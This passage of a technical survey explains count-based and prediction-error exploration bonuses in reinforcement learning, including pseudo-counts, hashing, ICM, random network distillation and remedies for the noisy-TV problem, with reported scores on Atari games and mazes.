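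A3C scored much lower with the same kind of bonus, averaging 142 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames. The average rose to 1,127 when losing a life no longer ended the training episode.

### A neural density model

CTS is a crude model of images, so Ostrovski and colleagues replaced it with a small version of PixelCNN, a neural network that also predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. The theory of pseudo-counts requires a density model to train on every frame exactly once, in order, never to lower the probability of a frame it has just seen, and to learn more slowly over time, at a rate of 1/n. But neural networks usually train on random batches at a learning rate chosen for stability, and their updates sometimes overshoot, which can lower the probability of a frame they have just seen.

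Ostrovski and colleagues found that the network could learn from frames in the order they arrived. They kept its learning rate constant, multiplied the prediction gain by 0.1/√n so that it would shrink over time, and replaced negative gains with zero.

With these changes, PixelCNN reached a higher maximum score than CTS in 52 of 57 games. On Private Eye, it scored 15,807, compared with 8,359 for CTS. But on Montezuma's Revenge, the game that had prompted the work, it scored 2,514, compared with 3,706 for CTS, so a better model of the images did not lead to better exploration there.

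PixelCNN keeps adapting to recent frames, so its bonus never quite disappears. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent continued to earn a small reward for switching rooms, and Ostrovski and colleagues describe these rewards as milestones that the agent learns to return to. The agent also kept going back to one side of a room with torches, where there were no points to collect.

### Hash codes

A simpler method is to sort frames into bins and count the visits to each bin. *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) does this with SimHash, which multiplies the frame by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the k results. Similar frames tend to get the same string of signs. The bonus is β/√n, where n is the number of times that string has come up.

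The results depend heavily on k, the length of the code in bits. With k = 16 there are only 65,536 possible codes, so very different situations share a count. With k = 512, small details of the image change the code, so almost every image counts as new. In Frostbite, the average score was 3,326 with k = 16, 4,683 with k = 256 and 1,117 with k = 512, compared with 2,869 for the same algorithm without a bonus. In Venture, however, k = 512 gave the best result of the five values tested.

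SimHash applied directly to pixels scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. Tang and colleagues raised this to 75 by first compressing the frames with a neural network, and to 238 by dividing the screen into square cells and hashing the average colours of each cell. They think their scores stayed far below the 3,439 of Bellemare and colleagues partly because their learning algorithm, TRPO, unlike DQN, does not reuse old experience.

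### Counting through predicted visits

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2018), in *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation*, derived a count from the successor representation, which the agent can learn anyway. For each state, it lists how often the agent can expect to visit every state from then on, with later visits discounted by a factor γ per step. Since the agent is always in some state, the fully learned list adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 20 for γ = 0.95. If the estimates start at zero, a state's total grows toward this value as the agent updates it, so the current total roughly indicates how often the agent has updated that state.

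With a learning rate of 0.1, the total for a state rises to 0.1 on the first visit and 0.19 on the second, assuming the next state's total is still zero. The bonus is proportional to 1 divided by this total, so it falls from 10 units to about 5.3, and eventually to 0.05.

Machado and colleagues proved a link to visit counts for a simplified version. The total for a state with n visits lies between 1 + γ − γ/(n + 1) and that figure plus γ²/(1 − γ). These bounds are very loose. With γ = 0.95, they are 18 apart, and the number of visits shifts them by less than 1.

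The experimental evidence is better. RiverSwim is a chain of six states with a reward of 5 near the start and a much larger one at the far end. The agent can reach the larger reward only by moving against a current. An ordinary learning algorithm collected 24,770 points in 5,000 steps, so it must have taken the small reward almost every time. The same algorithm with the bonus averaged 1.2 million points.

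In Atari games, a network learns features of the screen, and the agent predicts how active each feature will be in the future instead of how often it will visit each state. The table gives the average scores that Machado and colleagues reported after 100 million frames with sticky actions. The column without a bonus shows the scores of their own network with Monte Carlo returns.

| Game | No bonus | CTS | PixelCNN | Successor representation |
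|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,942 | 1,672 | 1,395 |
| Private Eye | 113 | 33 | 14,386 | 104 |
| Venture | 1,220 | 0 | 856 | 1,349 |
| Gravitar | 1,078 | 200 | 275 | 457 |

No counting method is best in every game. The agent without a bonus did best in Gravitar and nearly best in Venture, so a good score in either game is weak evidence that a bonus helps. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested several bonuses on the same agent and found that the newer ones were not significantly better on Montezuma's Revenge.

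### What counts as the same state

CTS treats two frames as similar if they have the same small patches of pixels in the same places. PixelCNN uses the same weights across the screen, so it can also recognise a familiar pattern in a new place. SimHash treats frames as identical if they have the same code. With the successor representation, similarity depends on features that the network learns partly by predicting the next frame.

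These choices determine what the agent looks for. Suppose the explorer in Montezuma's Revenge picks up the key and turns back towards the door. If the code records only the room and the explorer's position, the agent earns almost no bonus on the way back because it has already visited those positions. If the code also records whether the key is still there, every position in the room counts as new once the explorer has taken the key, and the agent earns a bonus for walking to the door.

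Tang and colleagues tested this. They built a code by hand from the console's memory, using the room number, the explorer's approximate position, and the states of the laser gates and some objects, such as doors and keys. An agent with this code averaged 5,661 points. When they added the positions of the enemies in the first two rooms, the average fell to 1,672. Each enemy movement produced a new code, so the agent could earn bonuses by watching enemies from a distance instead of going to other rooms.

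Replacing the true enemy positions with random numbers raised the score to 3,112 points. The random numbers spread the visits to each place over many codes, which makes every bonus larger but still favours rarely visited places. The true positions instead make rooms with moving enemies look newer than other rooms. An agent needs to know where enemies are to survive, so information that helps it play well can still be the wrong thing to count.

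Later methods have mostly left this choice to a neural network. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Narayanan S. et al., 2017) counts the features the agent uses to estimate values, so a state is novel if its features are rare. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) groups frames into clusters and keeps a count for each. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) notes that elliptical bonuses, which measure how unusual a state's features are, also reduce to counts if each state has its own feature.

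Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, count visits without a density model. Each time the agent sees a frame, the program flips a coin that gives +1 or −1, and a network learns to predict the result from the frame. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction is the average of all the flips for that frame. After n visits, the square of this average is 1/n in expectation. After three visits, for example, the square is 1 if all the flips agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1/9 otherwise, for a mean of 1/3. Flipping many coins at each visit makes the estimate of 1/n more precise.

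Lobel and colleagues report that their network recovered the true counts in two small environments with image observations, where earlier pseudo-count methods did not. But in a large game, the network still has to treat some different frames as alike.

The same difficulty arises in language models. *CDE* (2025) tried hash counts on numerical summaries of a model's written reasoning, but the summaries did not separate different ways of reasoning, so the counts did little to help exploration. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) instead uses learned pseudo-counts to pick out solution attempts that pass through rarely explored decisions.

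## Curiosity as prediction error, and random network distillation

An agent can measure novelty by its prediction error, as well as by counting how often it has seen something similar. It trains a model to predict what it will observe after each action, and its bonus is the model's error. The error is small in a familiar room, where the model has had plenty of data, and usually larger in a new one.

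### Curious controllers

Using prediction error as a curiosity reward predates deep reinforcement learning. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, combined a controller, which chooses actions, with a neural network that predicts how the environment will respond. The controller received a reward whenever the prediction was wrong, so it learned to bring about situations that the network could not yet predict. As the network trained on those situations, its predictions usually improved and the reward shrank. The controller then got "bored", as Schmidhuber put it, and turned to something else.

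In the same year, Schmidhuber pointed out in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) that if part of the environment is random, the network never learns to predict it, so the controller keeps earning rewards there without learning anything. He proposed rewarding improvements in the network's predictions instead of its errors. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), he wrote that his original scheme had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that a model improves wherever its error is high.

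Researchers working on deep agents nevertheless went back to plain prediction error, partly because improvement in a model's predictions is hard to measure. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. They kept the error as the bonus and changed what the model has to predict.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

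If the model predicts the next frame pixel by pixel, an agent that sees a tree with leaves moving in the wind can earn a bonus forever by watching it, because the model cannot predict where each leaf will be. Pathak and colleagues distinguish between things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, and things it doesn't control that don't affect it, such as the leaves. They wanted the bonus to depend on the first two kinds but not the third.

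Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) contains a network φ that turns each observation into 288 numbers, called features. Two other networks work with these features. The inverse model receives the features of two successive states, s and s′, and predicts which action a the agent took between them. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L_I = −log p(a | φ(s), φ(s′))

An inverse model that guesses at random among four actions gives each a probability of 0.25, so its loss is 1.39. If it gives the correct action a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.11.

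The forward model receives the features of the current state and the action, and predicts the features of the next state. Its loss is half the squared distance between the prediction φ̂(s′) and the actual features:

L_F = ½ ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The bonus is this error times a constant. Training minimises 0.8 L_I + 0.2 L_F, where L_I is the inverse model's loss and L_F is the forward model's. Without the inverse model, φ could give every frame the same features, which would be perfectly predictable and useless.

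The inverse model is also meant to make φ exclude the leaves. They move the same way whether the agent steps left or right, so they do not help the inverse model infer the agent's action. A wall that shifts right on the screen is good evidence that the agent moved left. Training therefore favours features that describe the wall, and the forward model never has to predict the leaves.

By this argument, training encourages φ to leave out the leaves, but does not guarantee that it will. φ may also leave out too much. The position of an approaching car does not help the inverse model predict the agent's last action, so training does little to make φ represent the car until it hits the agent. The argument also does not cover randomness that the agent causes itself, for example by changing the channel on a television.

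### VizDoom and Super Mario Bros.

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in VizDoom, a research version of the 3D shooter Doom. The agent had to find a vest in one of nine connected rooms. The game's only reward was 1 for finding the vest, and each episode lasted at most 2,100 steps. The researchers compared plain A3C with two versions that received a curiosity bonus, one from ICM and one from errors in predicting pixels.

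When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, plain A3C failed but both curious agents learned the task. From 350 steps away, only the ICM agent succeeded, with a perfect score in 66% of its runs, presumably two out of three, since Pathak and colleagues ran each algorithm three times.

They then replaced 40% of the image with white noise in the 270-step task. The ICM agent still learned to find the vest, while the pixel agent did much worse than before. Inverse-model features should handle this kind of distraction best, because the noise was unrelated to the agent's actions.

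Any extra reward changes an agent's behavior, so Pathak and colleagues also trained agents with random numbers as the bonus, and none reached the vest. VIME, an earlier method that rewards information gain, averaged 46% on the 270-step task, compared with 100% for ICM. But VIME ran with a different learning algorithm, and its scores came from another group's experiments.

In Super Mario Bros., the agent crossed more than 30% of the first level without any reward from the game, and learned to dodge and kill enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest it learned this because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, which soon becomes predictable. The agent got no further than a pit 38% of the way through the level. Jumping across takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and the agent dies if it gets the sequence wrong. As in the combination lock, the agent learns nothing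 about what lies beyond until it has completed the whole sequence once.

The agent's experience on the first level helped somewhat on the second. After 1.5 million more training iterations on the second level, it covered an average distance of 466, compared with 400 for an agent trained equally long on the second level alone. An agent trained only on the second level for 3.5 million iterations reached 456, and the difference from 466 is well within the margin of error.

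On the third level, further training made the agent worse. It covered a distance of 319 with its policy from the first level unchanged, but only 98 after more curiosity training. The agent got stuck at a difficult point and could already predict almost everything up to that point, so its bonus fell close to zero and its policy slowly deteriorated. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom.

### Curiosity alone in 54 environments

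In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with no extrinsic reward in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two physics simulations and two 3D mazes. They used the game scores only to evaluate the agents.

Burda and colleagues also compared four kinds of input for the forward model: raw pixels, random features, variational autoencoder (VAE) features, and ICM's inverse-dynamics features. Random features come from a network that keeps its initial random weights. A VAE learns to compress each image into a short code from which it can approximately reconstruct the image. The researchers wanted features that are compact, contain everything important about the image, and stay stable during training. If the features keep changing, so do the forward model's prediction targets and the bonus.

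| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| VAE | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse dynamics | Yes | Maybe | No |

Curiosity based on predicting pixels worked badly in every environment tested. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Inverse-dynamics features beat random features in only 55% of the games, so learning the features made little difference in Atari. Burda and colleagues think random features did well because they are stable and Atari images are simple.

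Learned features had an advantage when the images changed. Agents trained on one daytime level of Super Mario Bros. adapted well to another daytime level with either kind of feature, but only those with inverse-dynamics features adapted well to a night level.

A random agent is easy to beat, but in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse. Curiosity worked much better in Super Mario Bros., where an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The bonus was still forward-model error, as in ICM. Burda and colleagues attribute their progress over the earlier Mario agent to using PPO and training about 100 times longer. Running more copies in parallel improved the results further.

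An agent that never sees the score can still collect points in Breakout, where the player earns points by bouncing a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick disappears when hit, and the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent earns a larger prediction-error bonus by continuing to hit them. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers often build games so that players who look for new things also make progress.

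The two goals can also lead to different behavior. Against the computer opponent in Pong, the curious agent tried to prolong the game instead of winning it. When Burda and colleagues let it control both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that the emulator malfunctioned. In Bowling, the curious agent outscored agents trained on the game's reward. OpenAI, where Burda and Edwards worked, thinks the agent was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes unpredictably after a strike.

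Curiosity was more clearly useful in a nine-room maze with a single reward at the end. PPO never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but usually learned to reach it every time with one.

### How "game over" gives away the task

Most learning algorithms receive a signal when an episode ends and count no rewards after that point. Burda and colleagues removed this signal because the agent can infer the task from it.

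A squared prediction error is never negative, so a curiosity bonus based on it always rewards survival too. For example, if an agent earns a bonus of 0.1 at every step with a discount factor of 0.99, its return is 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 if the game goes on indefinitely and 0 if it ends now. The agent therefore learns to stay alive even if nothing new lies ahead.

In many games, an agent can score mostly by staying alive. Burda and colleagues note that an agent can get a high score in Breakout without curiosity if it receives a reward of 1 for every step it survives. If the rewards are negative, the agent instead tries to end the game as soon as possible.

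Without the end-of-episode signal, losing the last life only moves the agent to the starting screen of the next game. The agents still avoided dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict what would happen there. Burda and colleagues say earlier experiments without extrinsic rewards had overlooked the problem with this signal, so some of the skill that seemed to come from curiosity in those experiments may have come from the signal instead.

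### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, in which Burda and colleagues introduced RND, lists four reasons why a model's prediction can be wrong:

1. The model has seen few similar examples. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove.
2. The outcome is partly random. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of data would remove.
3. The model lacks information it needs, or is too simple to represent the right answer.
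4. The model could represent the right answer, but training fails to find it.

Prediction error indicates novelty only when it comes from a lack of similar examples. An agent that earns a bonus for any prediction error also earns one for watching random events, which is known as the noisy-TV problem.

RND avoids randomness in the outcome by asking the model a question that always has the same answer for the same observation. It uses two networks. The target network f starts with random weights and never changes. It turns an observation x into a list of numbers that have no particular meaning. The predictor network f̂ receives the same observation and learns to produce the same numbers. After each step, the agent receives the bonus

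i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where x is the new observation. Suppose the target's output for a frame is (0.8, −0.3) and the predictor's is (0.2, 0.1). The bonus is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If training on similar frames brings the predictor's output to (0.7, −0.2), the bonus falls to 0.02.

The predictor does not have to predict what will happen next, and it can have the same architecture as the target, so some setting of its weights can match the target's output. This avoids the second and third sources of error, but training can still fail to find those weights.

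Burda and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to check whether the prediction error measures novelty. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of images of one other digit, and tested it on new images of that digit. Its error was lower when it had trained on more examples of the digit. Ordinary training also did not make the predictor copy the target perfectly on every possible input in this test. This addressed an objection to the method, because a predictor that did so would give no bonus even for new observations.

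RND can still be vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem, although OpenAI described it as immune. The target network's output is fixed for each screen of static, but every such screen is a new input, and the predictor may need a lot of data before its error on static becomes small.

RND is closely related to the randomised prior functions described earlier, in which a trained network learns to cancel the output of a random one wherever it has data. Burda and colleagues showed that the two methods have the same training problem when the correct combined output is always zero. They interpret the RND error as an estimate of how much an ensemble of such networks would disagree. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves a related result for infinitely wide networks, where the expected RND error equals the variance of an ensemble's predictions.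 The theorem helps explain why RND works, but it does not guarantee accurate bonuses in real agents, whose networks have limited width.

### Normalisation and separate returns

The target network is fixed, so it cannot adjust to very large or very small inputs as a trainable network can. If the inputs are poorly scaled, its output may hardly vary from one frame to the next, leaving the predictor almost nothing to learn. Burda and colleagues therefore normalize each pixel by subtracting its running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation, then clip the result to between −5 and 5. They get initial estimates of the mean and standard deviation by running a random agent for a short time before training.

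The size of the prediction error also differs between games and changes during training, so a bonus weight that works in one game may be far too high in another. Burda and colleagues therefore divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns. According to OpenAI, details like these determined whether an agent never left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge or could pass the first level.

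RND also stops counting extrinsic rewards at "game over" but continues to add up intrinsic rewards across games, so the intrinsic return includes rewards for new things the agent may find in later attempts. Burda and colleagues explain this choice with the example of a player, Alice, who is trying a tricky move to reach a suspected secret room. If her future reward drops to zero at "game over", she may decide that the move is too risky, even though failing would lose her only the time it takes to play back to the same place.

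Extrinsic returns, which come from the game score, still stop when the game ends. Otherwise, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose, and collect it again in the next game. A bug once made extrinsic returns continue across games, and OpenAI noticed only when the agent's value estimates began to rise and fall in a suspiciously regular pattern.

To handle both rules, the agent's network has two outputs, called value heads. One estimates the extrinsic return, V_E, and the other estimates the intrinsic return, V_I. The agent adds them to get the total value, V = V_E + V_I. The two heads can also use different discount factors, and the best agents used 0.999 for extrinsic rewards and 0.99 for intrinsic rewards. At 0.999, a reward 300 steps away keeps 74% of its weight, compared with 5% at 0.99.

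### Montezuma's Revenge without the score

Burda and colleagues first trained RND agents on Montezuma's Revenge with the bonus alone. The agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms, and one run found 21. Agents whose intrinsic returns continued across games found more rooms than those whose returns stopped at "game over".

In four of the five runs with the best setting, the agent's best game scored 6,700 points, although its reward did not include the score. It had to pick up keys and open doors to reach new rooms, and the game gives points for both. But it had no reason to repeat these actions once they became familiar, so its scores did not stay high. Including the game score in the reward gives the agent a reason to keep repeating them.

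Burda and colleagues then used both rewards and varied parts of the method:

- Continuing intrinsic returns across games still led to more rooms, but the average score stayed about the same.
- When both returns stopped at the end of the game, two value heads were no better than one. Their main benefit is that they allow different rules for the two rewards.
- Raising the discount factor for the game score from 0.99 to 0.999 improved the score considerably. Doing the same for the bonus made it worse.
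- A bonus based on how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the current frame did better than no bonus, but worse than RND.

The autoencoder result suggests that targets other than a random network's output can work. Reconstructing the current frame is also a prediction problem whose answer does not depend on chance.

### Scores on six games

For their main comparison, Burda and colleagues trained policy networks with memory on six hard-exploration games with sticky actions. The table gives the average scores at the end of training.

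| Game | RND | PPO without a bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,188 |

The bonus made the largest difference in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. In Private Eye, RND still scored far below the average human and below the 15,807 that Ostrovski and colleagues had reached with pseudo-counts. In Gravitar, PPO was already better than the average human without the bonus, and in Solaris the bonus did not help. Neither PPO nor RND found any positive reward in Pitfall!.

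Burda and colleagues believed RND was the first method to beat the average human on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. OpenAI acknowledged that another method submitted to a conference at the same time had also done so, though by a smaller margin.

The comparison with PPO shows that the bonus helped, but a comparison with older methods is less clear because most of the RND experiments ran for 1.97 billion frames. That is about a year of continuous play and almost ten times the usual 200 million frames.

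Results also varied widely between runs. Burda and colleagues got very different results when they repeated one of their best settings with ten runs instead of five. They think a single choice, such as going left or right from the first room, can determine much of an agent's final score. Small differences in average scores on this game are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

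### More games in parallel

An RND agent collects experience from many copies of the game at once. Average scores rose when Burda and colleagues increased the number of copies from 32 to 128 and then to 1,024. With 1,024 copies, the agents reached an average of 10,070 points, and the best run averaged 14,415. According to OpenAI, each run found between 20 and 22 rooms.

More data would normally make the predictor learn faster too, so the bonus would fade sooner. To prevent this, Burda and colleagues trained the policy on all the data but the predictor on only a quarter of it with 128 copies of the environment, and about 3% with 1,024. This gave the agent more experience with each new discovery before its bonus disappeared. Bellemare and colleagues had used Monte Carlo returns to address the same problem.

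The highest single score came from a smaller experiment that ran for longer, with 32 copies and 1.6 billion frames. The average was 7,570 points, but in one run out of ten the agent visited all 24 rooms, passed the first level once and scored 17,500. This shows that an RND agent can finish the level, but not that it can do so reliably.

### The last two doors

Burda and colleagues conclude that RND is good enough for local exploration, such as finding out what happens when the agent touches an object or avoids it. It does not solve global exploration, which requires coordinated decisions over a long time.

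In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must save two keys for the last two doors, but the bonus from random network distillation for doing so is too small to make up for the immediate reward for opening easier doors. Burda and colleagues report that the agent tries the right strategy only rarely, by accident.

An R-MAX agent would assign a high value to actions it has never tried and could plan a route to them. An RND agent receives its bonus only when it arrives somewhere new, so until it has been through the last two doors, it has experienced no reward that would make saving the keys worthwhile.

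## The noisy-TV problem and rewards for learning instead of surprise

The noisy-TV problem began as a thought experiment. An agent earns a bonus whenever its model fails to predict the next observation, and its environment contains a television showing random static. As the agent collects data, the model's error falls everywhere except in front of the television, so watching static eventually earns a larger bonus than anything else the agent could do.

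A fair coin has the same effect as a noisy TV. Suppose the model predicts each flip, with heads coded as 1 and tails as 0, and the bonus is the squared error. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 on every flip. With a discount factor of 0.99, flipping the coin forever is worth 25, while a new room whose bonus starts at 1 and halves at every step is worth about 2.

A better model does not solve the problem. In their large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues point out that if the bonus is the negative log-probability of the outcome, even a perfect model leaves an expected bonus equal to the outcome's entropy. The agent then looks for the most random transitions.

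### Static, remote controls and hard problems

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes between state noise, where the television is on whatever the agent does, and action-triggered noise, where the agent has a remote control. ICM's inverse-model features offer some protection against state noise but much less against action-triggered noise. With a remote control, a random picture is evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training the inverse model to predict the agent's action encourages the features to represent the picture.

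An agent can also get stuck on something that is not random. A pseudo-random number generator follows a fixed rule, but a small network cannot learn that rule, so it cannot predict the output. An agent also cannot predict outcomes that depend on information it lacks, such as the order of a shuffled deck of cards. Burda and colleagues warn that a weak model, a poor learning algorithm or missing information can trap an agent just as true randomness does. The remedy depends on the cause, since a larger model might learn the generator's rule but could not predict true randomness.

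### Agents that got stuck

Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in their games, so they tested for it by adding a television to the nine-room maze described earlier, which has one reward at the end. The agent could use an extra action to switch the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-model features and random features. Given enough time, some agents still learned to collect the reward consistently.

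The RND experiments unintentionally produced a trap. Burda and colleagues compared RND with an agent that differed only in its prediction task, which was to predict random features of the next frame from the current frame and the action. This agent averaged 400 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 8,152 for RND, and 33 on Private Eye, compared with 8,666.

By the end of training, the agent was moving back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether one more step at the edge of a room would take it across. If a step fails a quarter of the time, the best prediction is a weighted average of the two rooms' features, and the expected squared error is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, times the squared distance between those features. Sticky actions make every movement slightly uncertain, but at a room boundary the whole screen depends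 on the outcome, which probably explains why the agent settled there.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, found another natural trap in Bank Heist, a game in which the player drives a getaway car through a maze and robs banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and returns. An ICM agent trained without the score learned to keep driving in and out, dropping dynamite whose explosions it could not predict either.

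The agent's score rose as it did this, because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. A version that discounted unpredictable events covered more of the maze and scored fewer points. The game score is therefore a poor measure of exploration here, and a researcher who looked only at scores would have missed the noisy-TV problem.

### What RND does and does not remove

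RND's fixed target removes two causes of prediction error, randomness in the outcome and limits of the model, but error can still come from a lack of similar examples or failures of training. This protects RND at the room boundary, where both possible screens soon become familiar. A television that can show thousands of pictures is harder, because each picture is new to the predictor. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with random photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images. RND and ICM both beat pixel prediction without this action, but were vulnerable once it was available. The researchers suggest that RND can escape a television with few pictures but not one with many.

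*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner et al., 2026) reported similar results in MiniGrid, a set of grid-world puzzles. When an otherwise useless action randomly changed the colors of the floor or an object, RND's successes fell to nearly zero on all three tasks. In a button puzzle where the robot's arm changed color, RND kept most of its coverage. These experiments applied RND to the internal states of a learned world model instead of screens, so they are weaker evidence about the original method.

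### Rewarding progress or information

Under Schmidhuber's proposal to reward improvement instead of error, an agent gets no reward for predicting coin flips, because its error is 0.25 before and after training. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner used this idea, called learning progress, to control a robot in 2007. Their program divided the robot's possible situations into regions, gave each region its own predictor, and favored regions where the average error had recently fallen most. The reward is 0.3 in a region where the error drops from 0.9 to 0.6, and zero in a region where it stays at 0.25 or 0.01.

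The method has to compare errors on similar situations before and after learning. With images, it is hard to tell which situations are similar, and the average error on static also rises and falls by chance over short periods. Burda and colleagues decided against such measures for RND because they take a lot of computation and are hard to scale. An agent may also abandon a difficult problem if its model needs a lot of data before it starts to improve.

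Information gain, the change in the agent's beliefs, also shrinks toward zero when the only uncertainty left is chance. Suppose an agent is about to flip a coin and considers every possible bias equally likely. For the first flip, the expected surprise is 0.69 and the expected information gain is 0.19, measured in natural logarithms. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the expected surprise is still 0.69, but the expected information gain has dropped to about 0.005.

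VIME, which Rein Houthooft and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies this idea to neural networks. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the weights of its prediction network and updates it after new observations. The bonus is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one. The exact distribution is impractical to compute for a deep network, so VIME approximates it by treating each weight as an independent normal variable. Hou and colleagues describe methods of this type as computationally demanding and hard to scale to images.

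### Disagreement within an ensemble

Deepak Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta proposed a substitute in 2019 that needs less computation. The agent trains several prediction models that start from different random weights, and its bonus is the variance of their predictions. Before any training, three models might predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for the coin, which gives a bonus of about 0.08. After enough flips, they all predict 0.5. Every prediction is still wrong, but they are all the same, so the bonus is zero.

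The agent can compute this bonus without seeing the actual outcome. Plan2Explore, which Ramanan Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns a world model, simulates short sequences of actions in it, and trains the policy to choose sequences along which the ensemble is likely to disagree. The agent can therefore head for an unfamiliar place before it has received any bonus there, which it cannot do with RND.

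An ensemble requires the agent to train several models, which may all make the same mistake because they share their architecture and data. Ensemble methods are immune to the television only once every model has seen enough data to learn the average picture, although Joseph and colleagues call them immune "by construction". In their own tests, the ensemble method Plan2Explore lost coverage when a simulated four-legged robot could recolor the walls of its maze at random.

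### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues estimate aleatoric uncertainty directly and deduct it from the bonus. Their network has two outputs, a prediction of the next frame and an estimate σ̂² of how far off that prediction will be. For an error e, training minimises

e² / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) log σ̂²

The first term penalizes errors more when the predicted variance σ̂² is low, and the second keeps the model from predicting high variance everywhere. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error. The bonus is e² − ησ̂², where η sets how much of the predicted variance to subtract. For the coin, σ̂² approaches 0.25, so with η = 1 the average bonus approaches zero.

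In MiniGrid mazes with four and six rooms, one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer states when it had this action, while the aleatoric agent was almost unaffected. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the aleatoric agent clearly beat RND and ICM when agents had an action that displayed random photographs, but RND and ICM still did better without that action.

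Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction is not guaranteed to remove only noise. Their estimate of σ̂² is also least reliable in unfamiliar places, where the bonus matters most. The estimate rises to match any persistent error, so the agent may mistake a hard but learnable problem for noise and stop exploring it.

### Learning-progress monitoring

Hou and colleagues returned to Schmidhuber's idea with a method called learning-progress monitoring (LPM). It uses a dynamics model, which predicts the next observation, and an error model, which predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The method works as follows:

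1. The agent acts, and the program records the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error.
2. The error model estimates what this logarithm would have been, on average, for the previous version of the dynamics model in the same situation.
3. The bonus is the estimate minus the actual value.
4. At regular intervals, both models train on the recorded data.

If the expected error was 0.4 and the actual error is 0.2, the bonus is log 2, or 0.69. On static, the actual error is sometimes above the expected error and sometimes below it, so the bonus averages about zero.

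Hou and colleagues prove that a bonus of this form is at least a constant multiple of the information gain and that, under certain conditions, the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but this lower bound does not imply that a larger bonus means more information. The proof assumes normally distributed noise and averages over possible network weights, whereas the program averages over recent observations.

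In a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 states, LPM visited an average of 1,434 states when one wall showed static and 1,340 when an idle action brought up random photographs, the best result in both cases. It averaged 1,347.6 states across these two settings and a third without noise, 7.6% more than the next-best method. These figures imply that it visited about 1,269 states without noise, slightly fewer than the 1,276 visited by a method based on episodic novelty.

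In another test, a car had to gain speed on a hill, and the researchers counted how many of 100 combinations of position and velocity each method reached. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive random numbers instead of its position and velocity. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
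| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse-model curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

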